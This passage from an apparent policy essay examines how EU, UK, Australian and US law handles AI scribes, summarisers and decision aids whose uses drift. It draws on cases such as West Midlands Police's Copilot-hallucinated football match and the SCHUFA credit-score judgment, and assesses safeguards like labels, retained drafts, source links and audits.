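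These figures describe what the scribes can do. They don't measure how often doctors use the extra functions or how often the suggestions are wrong, and "likely" is not a formal ruling. The most popular products may also have more features than the rest of the market. Even so, the figures are good evidence that a product's original purpose can become outdated. Many of the scribes were designed and marketed for documentation, and the TGA thought some suppliers "may not have previously considered" the device rules. If so, some suppliers added functions covered by those rules without realizing it, which is roughly what Koops means by function creep.

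In August 2026 the TGA's Tracey Duffy told a conference that the review had found "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and too little monitoring of products in use. After 12 months of discussions, the TGA was starting compliance action against suppliers whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval (The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026)). Duffy said existing law was flexible enough and needed only refinements.

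### Different lines in Britain and the United States

Under April 2025 guidance from NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, a product that only produced a transcript was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarise probably was, and had to be registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) also reports a warning that products built on language models "may introduce new functions unintentionally". For example, a model asked only for a summary may add a plausible diagnosis.

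Few suppliers advertised that their products were registered. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a web-based review from November 2025, found 118 AI scribes available to UK clinicians. Suppliers explicitly described only nine as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. Others may have been registered without the supplier mentioning it, and some may only have transcribed speech.

The MHRA has since taken the more lenient view that scribes are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, noting that suppliers previously needed Class I registration to join the NHS's list of self-certified suppliers. On 29 July 2026, NHS England wrote to hospital trusts about the regulation of these products.

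A summariser that NHS England would probably have treated as a device in 2025 may therefore no longer be one, although its software hasn't changed. Makers of Class I devices generally certify their own products, so patients lose less outside scrutiny than it may seem. But makers of registered devices must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and those reports would have helped show how errors in notes affect patients. A scribe that goes beyond the MHRA's list, for instance by suggesting treatments, can still be a device.

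In the United States, a scribe can do more before the law treats it as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded from that category some software that gives health professionals recommendations, as long as they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely primarily on the software. The software also must not analyse medical images or signals. A scribe that suggests diabetes and shows which of the patient's statements led to the suggestion might qualify. In Australia, the same scribe would be a medical device, though it might be exempt.

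The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support relaxed the rules a little more. The agency had expected software excluded from device regulation to offer a list of options. It now does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exclusion. This spares doctors pointless alternatives, but a doctor who sees one suggestion has less to compare it with, and anchoring could make it harder to think of others.

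### A football match that never took place

An employee can put a general assistant to a new use by typing a different question, without any update to the tool. West Midlands Police in England learned this after advising on a Europa League match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, planned for 6 November 2025 in Birmingham. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had to consider whether Maccabi's supporters could attend.

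The police had good reasons to be worried. They expected large protests and had intelligence about calls in some local communities for people to "arm themselves". But their case relied heavily on the Maccabi supporters' behaviour at a match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

On 10 October the police commander in charge wrote to the group's chair to explain why the force preferred to keep the visiting supporters out. Some of the questionable information in the letter came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary inquiry report. On 16 October the group decided to bar the supporters.

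The decision caused a national row, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. The police supplied a written report for that meeting, which stated that Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023, a match that never took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, lists eight inaccuracies in the report. An interviewee at the force told Cooke's team that Microsoft Copilot had hallucinated the match. The committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query.

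The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it entered the file eight days later. But it was in the file when the group reconsidered the ban and kept it. The AI material in the letter of 10 October came early enough to affect the original ban. The police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

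Cooke mainly blames confirmation bias. According to the report, Maccabi supporters had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river", whereas the Dutch police said one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Some of the exaggeration had nothing to do with AI. The force said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure its chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200. Copilot probably strengthened a case the force already believed, and might have done less damage if the force had doubted it.

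The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report's information bypassed it. The commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing the report, which the most senior level of the force approved. The Home Affairs Committee also criticises the safety group for accepting the police account without enough challenge, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The false statement about the West Ham match is the kind that reviewers should find easiest to catch, because anyone could have checked it against a list of fixtures.

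The force took months to say where the match had come from. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee to correct this. The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

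The Independent Office for Police Conduct is still investigating. In August, it announced that it was examining possible gross misconduct by Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. No allegation has been proven. After Guildford retired, the acting chief constable paused the force's use of Copilot (The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*).

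### When the output is a program

An employee can also ask an AI to write software that then makes decisions without the AI. Suppose an analyst at Marta's benefits office asks a coding assistant for a program that calculates points for mobility. The rules give full points to anyone who cannot climb stairs "on most days", but the assistant's code gives them only to people who can never climb stairs. The analyst tests the program on two easy cases, one person who always manages the stairs and one who never does, and both results are correct. The office then uses the program for every claim, and Marta gets no points.

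The coding assistant has a low risk tier because helping someone write software is not a use listed in Annex III. Deciding who qualifies for benefits is listed, but the finished program may not count as an AI system. Under the Act's definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output, and the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system does this. A program that adds up points by fixed rules probably doesn't. The assistant's interpretation of the benefit rules could therefore affect the outcome of thousands of claims without either piece of software being high-risk under the Act.

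The office has the better argument on the definition, since the program itself infers nothing. It would say that people made the rules and the assistant only turned them into code, though it did so badly. One could object that a recital excludes only systems whose rules people alone have defined, and that here an AI wrote "any day". The draft rule on combined modules is unlikely to change this, because the assistant is no longer connected to the program when it runs.

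Medical device law deals with this better because it applies to software whether or not AI is involved. Suppose a hospital supplier uses the same assistant to write a dose calculator for a drug given at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A nurse enters a child's weight as 44 pounds (20 kilograms), but the program treats the number as kilograms and recommends 440 milligrams instead of 200. The calculator would be a device because it is intended for treatment, so its maker would have to show that it was safe.

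Code also has an advantage over a summary because it gives the same answer each time, so the benefits office could test it on a hundred old claims before using it. If someone found the mistake later, the office could correct the condition and recalculate every claim, provided it had kept the data. The office could not fix the summariser's omission in Marta's case this way, because the recording and the transcript were gone. But the program repeats its mistake for everyone in Marta's position, while a summariser might have mentioned the two days in bed for the next applicant.

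### Who becomes the provider

The EU addresses changed uses mainly through Article 25 of the AI Act, under which a customer can become a provider. This happens if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently, or if it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The important case for summarisers and assistants is when a customer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

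If Marta's office started using a general assistant to rank applicants by need, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. Once the rules apply, it would have all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original vendor would normally have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the office might have to document a language model that it can't examine.

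Article 25 applies only if the ranking is a new purpose, so the vendor's intention matters. Under the European Commission's draft, a disclaimer carries no weight if the vendor's own advertising contradicts it. A vendor whose advertisements show a case handler ranking applicants is therefore already the provider of a high-risk system, even if it disclaims that use. If the vendor consistently excludes the use in all its documents, from contracts to manuals, an office that ranks applicants anyway takes over the provider's role.

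Many vendors do neither and sell an assistant for office work. The draft treats a tool marketed for every use as also intended for high-risk ones. Taken literally, this rule would make many general assistants high-risk. Vendors can avoid that by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, and most presumably will. This would shift responsibility to their customers, many of which are less able to test a language model.

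Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the draft more strictly, advising that a disclaimer won't help if a system is realistically going to be used for high-risk purposes. That would keep more of the responsibility with vendors, but it goes beyond the Commission's text, which distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A vendor that consistently forbids a use can foresee that some customers will ignore the ban without intending them to. The TGA's approach is harder to avoid through careful wording because it also depends on how a reasonable user would use the design.

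### A change that nobody records

Article 25 works best when an organisation decides to change a tool's use. Such a decision comes with a project, a budget and probably a document describing the new purpose. The appeals officer made no such decision when pasting Marta's appeal and interview note into the summariser and asking for contradictions. The officer wanted to finish a case before the end of the day.

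It is unclear whether that request changed the system's intended purpose, which depends on the provider's own documents, none of which the officer wrote. One reading is that the purpose changes only when an organisation adopts the new use as a practice, but this would let an office avoid the rules by never writing anything down. The other is that using the tool for a high-risk purpose is enough, in which case a single question would require a conformity assessment, which takes longer than an afternoon to complete.

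A sensible rule might depend on whether the office knew about the new use, or should have known, and let it continue. If ten officers use a summariser to search for contradictions every week, the office can hardly claim that the tool is still only a summariser.

Who would be responsible is also unclear. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", and an office could argue that it never authorised a tool that an employee opened in a browser. But the employee was doing the office's work, and it would make little sense to treat a case handler as the provider of a high-risk system. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* reports that staff increasingly use AI without organisational oversight or training. An office that argues it isn't responsible for such use has little incentive to find out about it.

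Even clear answers to both questions would not cover a case like the one in Birmingham. If the match had been in the EU, the Copilot search would probably not have counted as high-risk, because the Act's list for policing includes only particular uses, such as assessing someone's risk of offending or the reliability of evidence in an investigation. Looking up a football club's previous matches is an ordinary search, even if the answer helps to bar the club's supporters from a stadium.

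An authority also has to find out that the change happened. An employee's query does not appear in the EU database, and the resulting text may not show where it came from. In the Birmingham case, which received far more scrutiny than a disability appeal does, inspectors reviewed about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. The chief constable told them that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and they learned about Copilot because another interviewee contradicted this.

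## Laws that ask how much an output influenced the decision

A law based on intended purpose would treat the Copilot query in Birmingham as an ordinary search, but under a law based on influence, it would matter how much the result contributed to keeping Maccabi's supporters out. EU data protection law and several American rules depend at least partly on influence, so they can apply to some outputs that the AI Act does not regulate.

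### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

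The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the EU's highest court whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

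In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article can apply to the credit score itself. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover a calculated score, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling. The score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because lenders drew "strongly" on such scores. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision, even though another company refused the loan.

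The court refused to treat the score as a mere "preparatory act" because doing so would have left a gap in the right to an explanation. A person affected by an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ this information, and the lender could not have given it because it didn't know how the score worked. Scoring of this kind is now prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

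A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) questions whether a score is so clearly a decision, and points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders behave. That description also leaves some room for argument, because banks might have refused many of the same people based on their own information. The refusals would then match the scores even though the scores had not caused all of them.

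### Whether a prose summary could count

SCHUFA's software calculated OQ's score automatically, whereas a case handler approved the page about Marta before anyone relied on it. If the approval was a real check, the page did not come from automated processing alone. Marta could argue that the handler only glanced at the page, but she would struggle to prove this from the file.

Influence is also harder to show for a summary than for a score. A bank can set a minimum score, and a court can then look at what happened to the people who fell below it. A summary has no such minimum, and a claims handler may rely on it just as heavily when granting a claim as when refusing one.

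The court's worry about a gap in protection also applies less to Marta. SCHUFA and the lender could each send OQ to the other, but Marta's benefits office both ran the tool and refused the claim. The gap would reopen if an outside tribunal relied on the page, because the tribunal would not know what the tool had left out. The judgment probably does not cover an ordinary interview summary that a person has approved. It is more likely to cover one that goes straight from the software to whoever decides, especially if it ends with an assessment such as "no significant limitation".

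Marta also has rights under the GDPR that don't depend on Article 22. She can ask for a copy of the interview note and have incomplete data completed, so she could add the two days in bed. But she would have to know about the note and act before the handler decided.

Later case law has strengthened the right to an explanation but has not extended Article 22 to prose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in this position must be able to understand which of their data went into the result and how. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, and a company that claims a trade secret must let the authority or court weigh that claim.

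The Digital Omnibus package that changed the AI Act also contains a proposal to amend Article 22. The European Commission's November 2025 text would turn the article into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Companies could use the exception for contracts even when a person could have made the decision. This would change when such decisions are lawful, but the text keeps the words "based solely on automated processing", so the SCHUFA reasoning would probably survive. Liberties, a civil liberties group, objects to the data part of the package, including its treatment of automated decisions in welfare. In May, *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Legance, described the GDPR changes as much more contested than the AI changes, on which negotiators had just agreed. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands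 the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still found that the two parts had "diverged sharply".

### Federal agencies and the "principal basis"

The American rules cover different organisations, but the easiest way to compare their thresholds is to apply each one to the same one-page summary in Marta's benefits office.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Executive Office of the President known as M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights or access to services. It can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Marta's page would probably qualify, because the handler relied on it in practice.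 The office could not avoid the requirements merely by pointing to a medical report that also mattered, because "a principal basis" means a decision can have more than one.

But the office would make this judgement itself. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefits, but it describes them as uses in which the AI already "serves as a principal basis". An agency could therefore argue that the presumption does not apply to its summariser. If it does apply, an official who disagrees with it must document why, and the agency must generally publish a summary of the reasons. The public would then learn more than it will from the EU database, where exempted providers no longer have to give their reasons.

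The memorandum's list also includes translation for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action", whereas the European Commission's draft would exempt tools that translate benefit applications. The memorandum does not list interview summaries, though they can inform a decision just as directly.

### Colorado's exclusion for summaries

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces it from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays the change (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The new law applies to technology that companies use to "materially influence" decisions about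 jobs, housing, public benefits and several other areas. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome.

Marta's page easily fits that description, but the law excludes any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) lists, as one proposed sign of influence, that the decision-maker saw only the output and not the primary evidence. This is almost exactly what happened to Marta, yet the notice confirms that a summarising tool's output falls outside the test. A law with an influence threshold therefore exempts the page because the tool's task was to summarise.

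The word "solely" limits this exclusion. When the appeals officer asked for contradictions, the tool was no longer just summarising, so the law might cover that request even though the vendor never advertised the function. Marta would then be entitled, within 30 days of losing the appeal, to a plain description of the technology's role, and she could ask for a human review. But the reviewer must consider only primary evidence that is "available", and the office had deleted the recording and the transcript.

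In August 2026 the department invited comments on two definitions of a trivial factor. One covers only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect. The other covers every factor that is not "a substantial factor", which would bring back much of the threshold that legislators had just replaced. Under the second definition, a company could more easily claim that its tool falls outside the law.

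Under both versions, a score, recommendation or similar output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it. Agreement proves little by itself, since a careful reviewer with an accurate tool will agree with it most of the time, but the presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records. Under the stricter version, a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output.

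The rules were still unsettled when the department held its hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for a narrower presumption than the one in the department's October draft. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

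### California and human involvement

California's rules also start to apply on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". To be covered in California, the technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, which is met when a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

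The rules may cover Marta's case even though a person refused her claim. The handler read only the page, although the transcript still existed five weeks after the interview. If the transcript was relevant information, the handler did not do what the rules expect of a human reviewer, and the office may have decided "without human involvement" in the legal sense. The office would reply that the handler had conducted the interview and so already knew what Marta had said.

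The National Law Review notes that organisations can use these tools and stay outside the definition if people are sufficiently involved. This gives companies a reason to improve their reviews, or at least to write procedures that look thorough. California's test therefore depends on what the reviewer did, not on what changed the reviewer's mind. If a handler read the transcript after the summary, the decision would fall outside the rules even if the summary had anchored the handler's judgment.

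The differences show up when the same tool serves different people in Marta's office:

| Use of the tool | Federal memorandum | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler reads only the summary | Probably covered | Excluded | Arguably covered |
| The handler reads the summary and then the full transcript | Arguable | Excluded | Not covered |
| The appeals officer asks for contradictions and relies only on the answer | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

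### When employers judge their own reliance

A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

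For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Some may not have used the tools the law covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave the output too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider reading a careers page cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law.

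Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common American rule of thumb for detecting possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that they didn't need to publish. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence of widespread law-breaking. It is much better evidence that a duty is hard to enforce when it depends on users' own accounts of how much they relied on a tool.

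### Influence or purpose

Under an influence test, a court can consider how a product is used, whatever the company calls it. SCHUFA described itself as a supplier of information, much as UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a guide, but the court looked at what lenders did with the scores. A purpose test would have covered SCHUFA only if regulators had listed credit scoring, as the AI Act now does.

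Its main weakness is timing, because the vendor of a new summariser has no decisions to study, whereas the Wiesbaden judges could draw on banks' established practice. Even once the tool is in use, nobody can tell from one file whether the handler would have refused Marta without the page. An office could give some handlers summaries and others full transcripts of the same interviews, then compare their decisions, though the result might change as handlers got used to the tool.

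Organisations also have a reason to play down their reliance on an output, and honest users can misjudge it. None of the Home Office's caseworkers felt that a summary had influenced their decision. A test based on the tool's intended purpose doesn't depend on what organisations or users report. A provider can apply it before launch, and an inspector can check the provider's answer against the sales brochure. But a brochure can't show what an appeals officer will type into the tool a year later.

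The AI Act's filter mixes the two approaches awkwardly, because providers have to consider material influence before their product has influenced anyone. Colorado's law divides duties more sensibly. A developer has to supply documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for, while the organisation using the tool has duties that depend on its actual decisions. If Colorado had not excluded summarising tools, its law could have covered Marta's refusal without requiring the vendor to predict it.

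An influence test should also handle old outputs better, since a note can influence a decision years after the software ran. The federal memorandum even covers risks from AI that influences a decision without anyone involved being aware of it. But someone still has to notice the output before its influence can be assessed. A tribunal that read Marta's interview note would find it filed under the handler's name and have no reason to ask how much a machine had influenced its ruling.

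## Safeguards and the evidence for them

If Marta's interview note contained a statement that software had drafted it, the tribunal would have a reason to ask about this. The benefits office could add that statement to its template once, with almost no effort, and later readers would see it even if they had never heard of the tool.

### Marks that survive copying

A label helps only if it is still there when someone relies on the text. Many systems store a document's origin in a separate data field, which isn't copied when someone pastes the text into a letter. A label written at the foot of the note is also lost if the handler copies only the line about the stairs. AI companies can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in a model's choice of words. It survives copying, but editing weakens it, and one short sentence can't contain a reliable one.

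A provenance record shows which text an AI produced, what source it came from, and who changed or approved it. Marta's refusal letter would link to the record for the interview note, which would link to the transcript. An outside tribunal could use these records only if the tribunal, the office and its software suppliers all had compatible systems. Provenance records for official summaries seem to be only a proposal.

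Simple labels are already in use. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office could find its AI-drafted reports because each contained the words "Draft One". This shows that labels make AI text easier to find, but not that readers check labelled text more carefully.

### Police reports in California and Utah

Two American states, California and Utah, require police to use labels. California's requirement, enacted through SB 524, is in *Penal Code section 13663*. Utah's is in SB 180, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

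| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Covers | Reports that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any police report or other law enforcement record made wholly or partly with generative AI |
| Label | A fixed sentence and the name of every AI program used, on each page or in the text | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content |
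| Signature | The officer reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct | The author read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Police keep it as long as the report | No duty |
| Audit trail | Police record who used the AI and which footage it used, and keep this as long as the report | No duty |
| Vendor's use of data | Only for the agency's purposes, under a court order, or to fix and improve the system | No duty |
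| Agency policy | Must require the label and signature | Must also list permitted tools and tasks, stress review and warn of possible discipline |

The requirement to keep the first draft is California's most useful addition, because the draft shows whether the software or the officer introduced a mistake. According to the bill's history on CalMatters (2025), an earlier version would have made police keep every draft. The audit trail must identify the footage, but the section does not require police to keep it. Without the footage, a lawyer can't tell whether the draft was true.

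*SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, contains a proposed amendment requiring the audit trail to also identify anyone who changed the report. The final law does not require this.

The analysis also quotes both sides on cost, though neither statement includes a figure. The public defenders who sponsored the bill said that Draft One could already do everything it required and that police only had to adjust the settings. That claim is hard to reconcile with EFF's finding that Axon designed the product to discard drafts. PORAC, an association representing police officers, expected significant costs for storage, training and administration.

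PORAC also objected that a label would make reports look unreliable and give defence lawyers an argument even when the officer had checked everything. Some careful officers probably will face unfair questions, but they can answer them with the recording, and without a label a lawyer might not know there was anything to ask. PORAC also worried that the law would cover spell-checkers, which looks exaggerated because the definition is limited to software that drafts a report's narrative. The definition may even be too narrow, since California's law probably doesn't cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a report, though Utah's probably does.

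The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department manual section *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires the label on every page, although the law allows it to appear in the body of the text instead. A follow-up bill in Utah would have made agencies publish their AI policies online. It passed the Senate 28–0 in February 2026 but died in the House in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Neither existing law sets a penalty for agencies that ignore it, and there seems to be no study of whether reports in either state have become more accurate.

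### How long to keep the recording

If Marta's office had kept the audio, the appeals officer could have settled the question of the stairs in a minute. That benefit is clear without an experiment, but keeping recordings puts privacy at risk. An interview about a disability contains details of illness, money and family life, some of them about people who never agreed to a recording. The longer the office keeps the recording, the more chances there are for someone to leak it or use it for a new purpose.

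The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised this problem with body cameras, which police adopted to make officers accountable but have increasingly become surveillance tools. The committee worried that vendors might use stored recordings to train facial recognition, though it had no evidence that this was happening with report-writing tools. Keeping recordings to limit one kind of scope creep can thus make another kind easier. California restricted what vendors may do with the data, but the exception for "system refinement" could allow many uses.

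A benefits office would do better to base deletion on when it decides a claim than on a fixed period. Marta's office deleted the audio after thirty days, before it had made a decision. It could instead delete the recording soon after granting a claim in full, and otherwise keep it until the appeal deadline passes or, if there is an appeal, until that ends. Forty minutes of compressed speech takes up about 20 megabytes, so storage would cost very little, though controlling who can open the files would cost more.

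### Links from each statement to its source

With source links, a handler could click on "Applicant can climb the stairs to her flat" and see the passage it came from. This helps keep a summary from swaying the decision it was meant to support. In Marta's case, following the link would have shown the two days in bed, because they were part of the same answer. It would not have revealed an omission from another part of the interview.

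The software supplier has to build the links, and the Home Office left them out of its asylum pilot to keep the technology simple. Early tests suggest people find them useful. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study in which eight participants considered the linked passages the right length 82% of the time. Without links, they often resorted to keyword searches. The study is too small to show whether links improve decisions.

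*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers listed sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some overreliance remained.

Most people don't check the references in a chatbot's answer. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) tracked users of several chatbots and found the most checking among ChatGPT users, who hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) who checked citations trusted the answers less, possibly because people with doubts check more.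 A handler deciding someone's income may be more diligent than a chatbot user with an idle question, but an office shouldn't assume so.

A tool could also shade every part of the transcript that the summary did not use, to show where omissions might be. But a one-page summary uses only a fraction of a forty-minute interview, so most of the transcript would be shaded, and the handler would still have to read it.

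### Forming a view before reading the summary

An AI output can influence people more when they read it before the source material. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary moved people's attitudes by roughly 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the customer reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) likewise found that a number shown before the background information pulled people's estimates towards it more strongly than the same number shown afterwards. Neither experiment involved officials, but both support a rule that people read the source before the AI output.

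Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of "cognitive forcing", or designing a task so that people have to think, but not every version works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings against a manipulative chatbot on 150 people. A simple warning at the right moment reduced the rate at which they followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no warning. The groups were too small to show that writing did harm, but writing added work without any detectable benefit. These participants wrote while the chatbot was already influencing them, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgements that people record beforehand.

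Such a rule would take Marta's handler little time. The handler could write one line about each part of the claim straight after the interview, before opening the summary. Under Colorado's proposed rules, a similar record could help a company show that an output had not influenced its decision. But an appeals officer who wasn't at the interview would have to read the transcript first. A 40-minute interview runs to around 6,000 words, which take about 25 minutes to read.

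An office could instead require handlers to support every refusal with the claimant's exact words from the transcript. This is less work than reading everything, and harder to fake than ticking a box saying they opened the file. A handler could still pick a misleading quotation. The rule seems untested.

Suppliers can also change how the software words its output. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk. This is a good reason to keep recommendations out of a tool, but doing so would not have helped Marta, whose summary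 contained none.

### Letting the claimant correct the summary

Marta knew about the two days in bed and had good reason to mention them again, so she was better placed than any other reader to notice the gap. She probably would have noticed it if the office had sent her the summary and given her ten days to correct it.

This safeguard delays the decision, and some claimants will need help reading the page or an interpreter to explain it. Others may use the opportunity to improve their story, though the handler can compare a correction with the recording. A claimant who misses a mistake, or is too ill to reply, should not lose the right to raise it later.

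People are fairly happy with AI note-taking in assessments of care needs if a human checks the output, according to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School. This shows what people accept, but not how many errors they would find themselves. Legal duties also tend to apply too late in the process. In California, state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about benefits must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. A refusal letter written by AI would need that notice, but a letter written by a person from an AI summary would not.

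### Limits on reuse and new functions

An office could block the reuse of old summaries by preventing staff from exporting them or by making the summaries expire after the decision. But this might leave the file without a record of the interview, and anyone determined to reuse the text could retype it.

Limits on what staff can ask the tool to do seem more practical. If the summariser had only a transcript button and a summary button, with no free-text box, the appeals officer could not have asked it to find contradictions. The officer might have opened a public chatbot instead, so the office would also need rules. These could follow Utah's law, which requires every police agency to tell its staff which AI tools they may use and for which tasks.

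Contracts can deal with changes made by the supplier. Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* observes that many "transcription" tools now also offer summaries, report writing or decision support. The office could require its supplier to announce new functions in advance and leave them switched off until someone has assessed them. Three events should trigger a new assessment of the risk tier:

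- a new function, such as searching for contradictions
- a new group of users, such as appeals officers who did not attend the interviews
- a link to another system, such as one that calculates points from the summary

Someone at the office has to be responsible for noticing these events. Routine fixes should not count, because a supplier might update its product every fortnight. When the supplier replaces the language model, the office could run twenty old interviews through the new version and compare the results, provided it has permission to keep the interviews. The Australian finding that eight of twelve scribes had probably become medical devices shows why triggers are needed, but it is not evidence that they work.

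### Audits, including the cases nobody flagged

A random audit compares a sample of finished summaries with the recordings. It won't catch every wrong summary, but it gives the office an error rate that doesn't depend on what busy handlers happen to notice. If a careful comparison takes ten minutes, checking 150 summaries takes 25 hours. If the auditors find no serious errors, and haven't missed any, the office can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 2%.

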